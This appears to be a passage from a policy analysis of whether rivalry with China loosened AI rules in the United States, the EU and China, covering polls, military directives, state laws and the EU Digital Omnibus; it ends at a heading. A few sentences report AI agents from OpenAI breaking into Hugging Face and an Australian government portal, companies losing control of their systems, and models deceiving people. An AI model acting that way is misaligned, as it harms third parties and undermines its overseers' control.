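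The results for rivalry are weaker. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the difference was only about 0.05 points for each step on the trust scale, or about 0.3 points between complete trust and none. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including Taiwan and the United States. People with more confidence in international rules were slightly more favourable to military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

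One result does resemble a security dilemma. People who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more. They may have reasoned that a dangerous technology is worse if only the enemy has it, or they may just have thought AI important. Jungherr and colleagues say that a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Many people had no opinion. Only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents rated all six uses, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where the answers might have differed.

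These publics give governments plenty of freedom to adopt AI under human supervision. They are most uneasy about the kind of weapon that Anthropic refused to power, so a government would have more public support if it kept a human in charge.

### Did military restraint give way?

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

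In January 2023, three months after the first chip controls, Biden's defence department revised the directive. It kept the rule on human judgement and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, so restraint survived while rivalry with China grew. The directive was still in force when Hegseth issued his 2026 strategy, and OpenAI's contract referred to it. But it is only department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

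International promises have fared worse. The United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the follow-up document in Seoul in 2024, and in February 2026 neither country was among the 35 of 85 participating states that signed the declaration at a third summit in A Coruña, Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted limits but feared restricting themselves while Russia and China moved quickly.

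Ukraine, the state under the heaviest military pressure, signed a non-binding promise that the two strongest powers declined, so exposure to a threat cannot by itself explain which states refuse restraint. However, Ukraine depends on European governments that favour such promises, and the text would not have stopped it from using any of its drones.

The American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations changed with the president. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a convention on conventional arms. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block a result, and by the autumn of 2026 they had agreed on principles but no binding rule. The General Assembly, which decides by vote, has tried to speed up the talks. In December 2024, 166 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted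 against it. A year later, with Trump in office, the United States voted against a similar resolution.

Hicks, appointed by a Democratic president, and Hegseth, appointed by a Republican, both pushed for faster military adoption of AI and gave competition as the reason. On that evidence, rivalry accelerated American plans for military AI under both parties. The limits on its use changed more between administrations than the push for speed did.

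## How to check whether rivalry loosened AI rules in the United States

People who claim that rivalry loosens AI rules most often cite the United States. Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in 2025, and his administration has since described its AI policy as part of a race with China. Over the same period, several states passed new AI laws, some aimed at the companies that are supposed to win that race. An explanation based on rivalry has to account for both the federal changes and the state laws.

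### The record since 2023

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but overriding state laws (preemption) generally takes an act of Congress. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so federal policy has changed with the president, while most binding duties on AI companies have come from the states.

| Date | Measure | Effect on AI rules | Is China the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
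| October 2023 | Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests | Tighter | No, though the order aims to keep the United States in the lead |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety-testing bill | No new rule | Not by the governor, but opponents of the bill cited China |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | Partly: he cites American technological leadership |
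| July 2025 | The Senate strikes a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | Unchanged | Yes, by supporters of the ban |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Looser | Yes: a race for global dominance |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53 on frontier models | Tighter | No |
| December 2025 | Trump orders federal challenges to state AI laws | Looser if the challenges succeed | Yes: a race with unnamed adversaries |
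| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on frontier models | Tighter from January 2027 | No |
| January 2026 | An Illinois law on AI in hiring takes effect | Tighter | No |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a light national standard | Looser if enacted | Partly: American leadership |
| September 2026 | White House Accord with six companies | Voluntary promises | Trump cites global competition as a reason not to go further |
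| December 2026 | The companies accept deadlines under the accord | Voluntary promises | No |

Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that no known model had reached. The Commerce Department proposed regular reporting by developers in September 2024 but had not completed the rule when Trump took office, so his revocation of the order removed a light and unfinished duty. The order also told the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, so in this case concern about rivals added a rule.

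California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports. The Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to disclose their use of it. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

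Some states have pulled back on AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. According to the privacy group EPIC, the replacement drops many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

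### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Trump then tried to act without Congress, through a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

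The bills in Congress became narrower. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a June 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers above the 10²⁶ threshold and would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress earlier that month, so Trahan may not need his support in 2027. By the end of November no attempt to override the states had become law.

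The scope of these proposals is a clue to their purpose. The ten-year ban would have suspended both state rules on frontier models and the Illinois law on hiring. If Washington only wanted to keep frontier laboratories ahead of China, it could have left the hiring law alone. The ban fits a general wish to spare businesses the cost of state rules better than it fits a plan to win a race with China.

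### Policy and the DeepSeek shock

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese model that shocked Americans. The release cannot have caused the decision, because Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order and to stop AI from censoring Americans, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge to cancel it. The release did strengthen the administration's argument for revoking the order, and a week later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek had shown that Trump was right.

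Later measures are harder to judge, because the House vote on the ten-year ban and the Action Plan both came after DeepSeek. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and discouraging state regulation. It also keeps some safety work, such as evaluating frontier models for national security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DeepSeek may well have strengthened the case for the plan. But California and New York also tightened their rules after DeepSeek that same year, so it cannot have been enough to loosen rules by itself.

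### Why rules tightened in 2023

Rivalry with China was already intense when Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He had restricted China's access to chips a year earlier and tightened those limits 13 days before the signing. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with his senior officials came back to China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

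The officials aimed that pressure at China's supply of chips. Slowing a rival this way doesn't require dropping safety rules at home, and a duty to report test results takes up little of a laboratory's time. So one of the four links in the claim, the belief that rules slow deployment, was weak or missing, as it was in the invented case of Norland.

Two other things had changed since the first chip controls. Officials became more worried about AI itself after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The companies were also asking for rules, and regulating an industry takes much less political effort when it wants to be regulated. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models.

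Rivalry could still explain the change if the United States felt safe enough to have safety rules in 2023, when Chinese models were far behind, and loosened them as its lead shrank. Abiri cites a Stanford comparison in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by only 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But Biden still wanted both safeguards and an American lead in his farewell address of 15 January 2025, by which time most of that gap had closed. The policy changed five days later, on inauguration day, after the lead had been shrinking for about a year.

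### One rival, fifty governments

All American states face the same rivalry with China, so differences between their AI laws must have another cause. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. California has the most to lose if strict rules end America's lead in AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, but it was the first state to pass a safety law for frontier models.

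The weakness of this test is that states do not run national defence, so a New York legislator can take the credit for a safety law while the whole country bears any loss of its lead in AI. That is probably the best argument for making AI rules at the federal level. But it supports a national rule, whereas the ten-year ban would have suspended the state laws without replacing them.

### How the race argument reached Washington

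Officials' speeches and orders mention China constantly, but people had used rivalry with China as an argument for years before it became policy. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Abiri adds that Zuckerberg's prepared notes made a similar argument against breaking up Facebook.

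At first, the argument led to more government action. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and other researchers with similar concerns then joined Biden's government and helped establish the chip controls.

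Companies later cited rivalry with China to argue against AI rules at home. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the reason he published was that it regulated models according to their size and cost more than the risk of their use. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Trump issued his order against state AI laws nine months later.

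Altman privately told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, the word's appearance in a speech or an order is weak evidence of why the government acted.

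Transformer gives good evidence of who made the argument but weaker evidence of whom it persuaded. The publication discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that also funded research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy. Its coverage is likely to be somewhat sympathetic to safety rules, but the advertisements and submissions are public, so anyone can check them.

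The government's decisions on chip sales are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its H200 shipments. If the government feared that a few weeks of safety tests would lose it the race, it would hardly have licensed these sales. David Sacks defends such sales much as Lutnick did, as a way to keep Chinese AI running on American chips. That is a coherent plan for winning a market, but a country can pursue it and still keep strict safety rules at home.

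### Party, lobbying or growth

A change of party explains the federal reversal well. Biden and Trump faced the same rival, and Trump cancelled Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. Party explains decisions in Congress and the states much less well. Nearly every Republican senator voted to strike out the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Democratic governors vetoed SB 1047 in California and signed the weaker law in Colorado.

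In Utah the dispute was between Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. Fiefia then ran against a sitting Republican state senator and won the primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He was one of 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against a three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

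If lobbying explains the looser rules, policy should resemble what companies asked for, and federal policy in 2025 largely did. Companies also spent heavily on elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates. Yet the industry lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, and the party that won Congress in November 2026 has promised to investigate AI companies. Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has called them misguided, so lobbying by the industry as a single bloc cannot explain chip policy.

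Hopes of growth would give a government reason to loosen AI rules even without a foreign rival. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions, but the argument does not depend on competition with China. Trump made a similar point after the November summit in Shenzhen. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, says he was open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He added that the United States was leading in AI "by a lot". A president who believes that has little reason to fear that safety tests would lose the country its lead, so money was probably the stronger motive.

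These explanations can all be partly true. Party politics explains when federal policy changed, and lobbying explains much of what the change contained. Rivalry with China probably mattered mainly because it made a business preference sound like national defence, which is persuasive when members of both parties want to stay ahead of China. Abiri suggests that officials who sincerely want security accept the national-defence argument partly because people tend to see contests as more zero-sum than they are.

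### The accord and its deadlines

The check on reversal is whether restraint returned while the rivalry continued. It did at the state level. California's law has bound the largest developers since January 2026, even though the United States has no agreement with China and there is no sign that China has become a weaker competitor.

The federal evidence is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force",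 whose task includes reaching out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

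- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological security, and the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord is legally unenforceable, and in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the race, but it is still a small restraint adopted without a deal with China. American companies had lost control of their own systems the summer before, which is a more likely cause of the accord than any change in the rivalry.

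According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in any major military action by AI. Bessent separated this from the AI race, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. Such an agreement is consistent with the claim that rivalry loosened US AI rules.

### What voters accept

Pollsters have asked Americans whether the United States should lead in AI and, separately, whether it should accept looser rules in order to lead. Politicians often use answers to the first question as if they answered the second.

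RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report answers to the first question. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) summarises answers to the second, from a poll by Change Research.

| Pollster | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
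|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important it is, from 0 to 10, for the US to lead the world in AI development and use | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
| Change Research | 23–28 March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if American companies become less competitive globally | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if the US may cede its lead in AI to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
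| Pew | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

RAND and Pew used different scales, so the fall from RAND's 72 per cent to Pew's 43 does not show that Americans lost interest. Neither poll measured what people would give up for the lead. When Change Research made voters choose, most chose stricter rules. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. In the March 2025 poll, a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development.

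Swartz reports majorities without giving their size, so a majority could be 51 per cent or 70 per cent. "Stricter" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, and the 2026 question described losing the lead as only a possibility. Voters might answer differently if the question named a particular rule and described the loss as certain. On the evidence so far, American voters want to lead in AI but do not accept looser rules to achieve that.

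Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, 12 per cent think the United States is, and 33 per cent are unsure. Most measurements put the United States ahead, so the public tends to overestimate China. If fear of China were enough to make people give up safety rules, one would expect Americans to do so. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that many of them want the opportunities AI offers, which is closer to hope for growth than to fear of a rival.

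In an NBC exit poll from the 2026 elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Data centres also cause local disputes over matters such as land and electricity, so the result does not show that voters want safety testing.

### Abiri's first premise: the lead must last

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI poses real problems for national security, but argues that the sacrifice can solve them only if three premises hold: the lead lasts, rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more security than poorly governed AI takes away.

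Abiri cites the shrinking gap in test scores and the falling cost of catching up as evidence against a lasting lead. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in two years. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though Abiri notes that the full development cost was probably much higher. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and models sometimes leak, as one of Meta's did in 2023.

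The American lead looks more fragile when measured by scores than by time. It has averaged only about seven months, but American companies have kept renewing it. Abiri's evidence can also support those who fear losing the lead, since each month of delay uses up a larger share of a small lead. The effect depends largely on the kind of delay. A test that held back every model by one month would shorten a seven-month lead once, to six months. A rule that slowed research by 10 per cent would shorten it by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about six years. The state laws passed so far are more like the test.

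The strongest reason to protect even a short lead is that AI may speed up its own development, as Segal argues. Abiri attributes a version of this argument to Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* and adds that safety discoveries would spread even to those behind. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But those technologies did not improve themselves. Abiri concedes that if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, loosening rules to gain it might be rational.

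### His second premise: rules must slow companies down

Most of Abiri's evidence that rules need not cause delay comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to approval by 40 per cent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, even as the number of approvals rose. These examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, so they don't show that a regulated company moves faster than an unregulated one. Drug review still caused delay after the reform. Abiri also admits that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

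At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the best practical case against state rules (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small firms suffer most, he argued, and may leave a state altogether. This is a convincing objection to fifty inconsistent sets of rules. Alan Butler of EPIC, on the same panel, also valued a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia thought even a three-year freeze on state rules was too long, because three years "is a lifetime in AI".

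The objection is weaker against safety duties for frontier laboratories, since the thresholds in these laws exempt small firms. Fiefia's bill, for example, put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. California's law was in force throughout 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still released or announced new frontier models. Nobody can know what they would have done without the law. But the pauses they announced that year followed accidents in their own systems, which suggests that poor safety can delay a laboratory more than filing a report does.

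### His third premise: being first must make the country safer

Abiri argues that loosening rules removes the tools governments need against cyberattacks, biological weapons and, eventually, AI that nobody controls. Model evaluations and checks on DNA orders work only if someone requires them, and a government cannot recall a dangerous model once it is public.

Abiri disputes the argument that democracies should build AGI first so that authoritarian states cannot shape it to their own values. He replies that rivals could steal or copy an insecure model, so building it first would not stop them from getting it. He also disputes the claim that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe, because laboratories already have full access to their models and, he says, still struggle to stop them from deceiving people. He points to genetic engineering, where scientists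 paused some research, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and then resumed under strict guidelines.

Bessent offered a more concrete defence on CNBC, saying that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier and supply the country's defences. This makes sense for cybersecurity, because whoever has the best model can find and repair weaknesses first. But he also claimed that any AI attack comes from Chinese models, which is false. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they also hacked an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In those cases the attack came from a laboratory in the leading country, much as Abiri would expect when companies race without enough control.

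Abiri's first premise, that AI spreads to rivals within months, creates a difficulty for his third. If the first is true, American rules alone can delay a dangerous capability only briefly, because developers in other countries don't have to follow them. Abiri proposes international coordination, but that requires the same rivals to agree. American rules can still prevent accidents in American laboratories, where the accidents on record so far have happened.

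The argument for deregulation needs all three premises, and which one fails depends on the rule. The second fails for a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident, because dropping that duty gains almost no time. For a moratorium, the argument depends on how long the lead would last and what it is worth. Johnson's warning that America would lose its edge under a moratorium is therefore a serious argument, but it is not a reason to oppose the laws in California and New York.

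## How to check the claim against the European Union, China and smaller states

The American record shows how one government behaved towards one rival. Testing a claim about states in general requires comparing states that face more rivalry with states that face less, and ranking them by rivalry before looking at the results.

A state can be exposed to rivalry in at least two ways. It has frontier exposure if its companies compete to build the best models, and military exposure if a hostile state could attack it. The United States and China have the most of both. South Korea and Japan have some capable AI companies and are close to North Korea and China. The European Union and the United Kingdom are well behind the leaders in AI and worry about Russia. Saudi Arabia fears Iran but buys most of its AI abroad. If rivalry makes governments loosen their rules, the United States and China should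 have loosened theirs most, followed by South Korea and Japan.

### How competition between governments changes rules

Governments competing for companies can end up in a race to the bottom only if companies can escape a rule by moving. Suppose a rule costs an AI laboratory $5 million a year, and moving abroad would cost it the equivalent of $2 million a year. The laboratory will leave, taking its jobs and taxes with it, unless the government drops the rule. If the government drops it and a neighbour then drops its own rule to stay attractive, both countries lose the protection and neither gains a laboratory.

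A rule about what companies may sell is much harder to escape. The EU's AI Act binds anyone who puts a model on the European market, so a company gains little by moving from Paris to Dubai if it still wants French customers.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that a market can raise standards in other countries under five conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce rules and willing to make strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one product than several.

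Suppose a company earns €10 million a year in Europe, and European rules cost it €4 million. It stays, because it still earns €6 million there. Selling a less careful version elsewhere would save it €2 million a year. If maintaining a second version costs €3 million a year, the company will sell the European version everywhere, and people in other countries will get European protection without a law of their own. If the second version costs only €1 million, the company will sell both, and people outside Europe won't get that protection.

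Some AI products are easy to split in this way. Apple and Meta withheld AI features from European users in 2024 and blamed EU rules. Splitting is harder when a duty applies to the model itself, because a company can hardly afford to train a second frontier model for Europe. Bradford's effect should therefore be stronger for safety tests on frontier models than for labels or features that a company can switch off by country.

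In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe a trade-off that governments and companies face in this competition between two risks. These are arbitrage, in which companies exploit the differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which the rules differ so much that companies struggle to work across borders. The paper suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, though the high stakes also push governments towards isolation. Abiri summarises the paper's forecast as a mostly fragmented system with occasional harmonisation. This differs from a general race to the bottom, although the paper also warns of one.

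Environmental rules offer the longest record of whether strict rules drive companies away. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Losses in trade and jobs fell mainly on industries that use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearness to customers and similar factors mattered more than the rules did to where companies invested. The review also found that the rules encouraged cleaner inventions, though usually not enough to offset the rules' cost.

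Governments may still react to a small danger. In a 2007 study of how American states enforced pollution laws, the political scientist David Konisky found that states responded to enforcement in the states they competed with, but he did not find the steady decline that a race to the bottom implies.

AI companies might be more mobile than steelworks, since they can serve customers from almost anywhere, but their threats to leave deserve some scepticism. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several European cities.

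### The European Union: one set of duties delayed, another enforced

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Google sell. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

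| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Looser for 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Looser for 12 months |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it | Looser |
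| AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Tighter |
| Supervision by the EU's AI Office | Narrower powers | Inspections, and penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover | Tighter |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The same | Unchanged |

For some products, the delay will last longer than 16 months. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system on the market before the new date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules until it makes such a change. A separate rule covers systems for public authorities.

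The official reason for the delay is administrative. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to late technical standards and to countries that were late setting up their authorities. The record supports this explanation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked two standards bodies in 2023 to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without standards, a company has to work out what the law's general requirements mean and cannot be sure that a regulator will agree.

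But late standards do not explain why the EU weakened the duty on staff knowledge. When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters that it was trying to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The wider package aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent for all businesses, and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Euronews (2025) reported that Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called the plan "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge.

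Foreign rivals are much less prominent in the law's stated reasons. Of the recital openings in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, four mention innovation, one of those also mentions competitiveness, and none mentions another country. But a legal preamble can omit motives, and the Commission's 2025 plan for AI, which Abiri cites, did aim to make Europe a global leader.

The timing of the delay fits several explanations. The Commission proposed it ten months after DeepSeek's release and nine months after Vance criticised European rules in Paris, but also three months after the standards bodies missed their second deadline. The choice of which rules to delay is more informative. Washington had the most reason to want relief for general-purpose models, because the largest developers are American, but the EU kept those rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus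 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they include duties for the largest models concerning systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to the public. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, though it may not use that power. Several American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with them, while Meta refused. The high-risk duties, by contrast, fall on thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. The EU gave relief to its own businesses and kept the rules that mostly bind foreign ones. This fits commercial competition better than a race to build frontier AI.

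Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act overregulates, doubts that even European businesses gained much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply then even if the standards are still late, unless the EU amends the law again.

### China: strict about content, lenient about growth

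China has no general AI law, but it regulates companies through a series of narrower rules. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe rules on the data used to train models, the content models may produce, and the reviews developers must complete before launch. They say China has judged the safety of models mainly by whether they threaten the regime. For example, a government-linked institute tests models on "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims.

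The regulator softened the 2023 rules before issuing them. The draft would have made companies responsible for the truth of their training data, while the final version called for effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempted research and products that the public does not use. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration, so the procedure evidently did not stop companies from launching products.

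China has been more willing to slow companies down in its rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. A December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when users showed signs of dependence. The final rules took effect in July 2026. As that date approached, the *South China Morning Post* reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing features. Beijing accepted slower deployment of these services while its rivalry with the United States was intense.

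China has moved away from a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan replaced the draft with a looser promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. A law that mostly promoted AI might have done little to restrain it anyway.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's rules look strict but the state enforces them with strategic leniency. The state invests in AI companies and buys from them as well as regulating them, so it has reasons to help them grow. She thinks this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that regulators are too slow to prevent.

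The softened draft and the missing general law support Zhang's argument. The rules on human-like services are harder to fit, unless Beijing thinks digital companions matter little to national power. Her earlier work gives that possibility some weight. Abiri cites her argument that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies such as AI. A strict rule on companions might similarly move engineers into factory software or chips. But if strict and lenient rules can both serve the rivalry, neither proves that rivalry was the motive.

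Wong and Fedasiuk see rivalry in China's diplomacy as well. A country that writes the standards other countries adopt makes exporting easier for its own companies and more expensive for foreign ones. Starting in 2023, China proposed several international AI plans before it founded its new AI organisation. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to compete by helping to write the rules. On their argument, rivalry can give governments a reason to make rules. But a rule that suits a country's exporters could still protect the public badly.

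### The US–China dialogue

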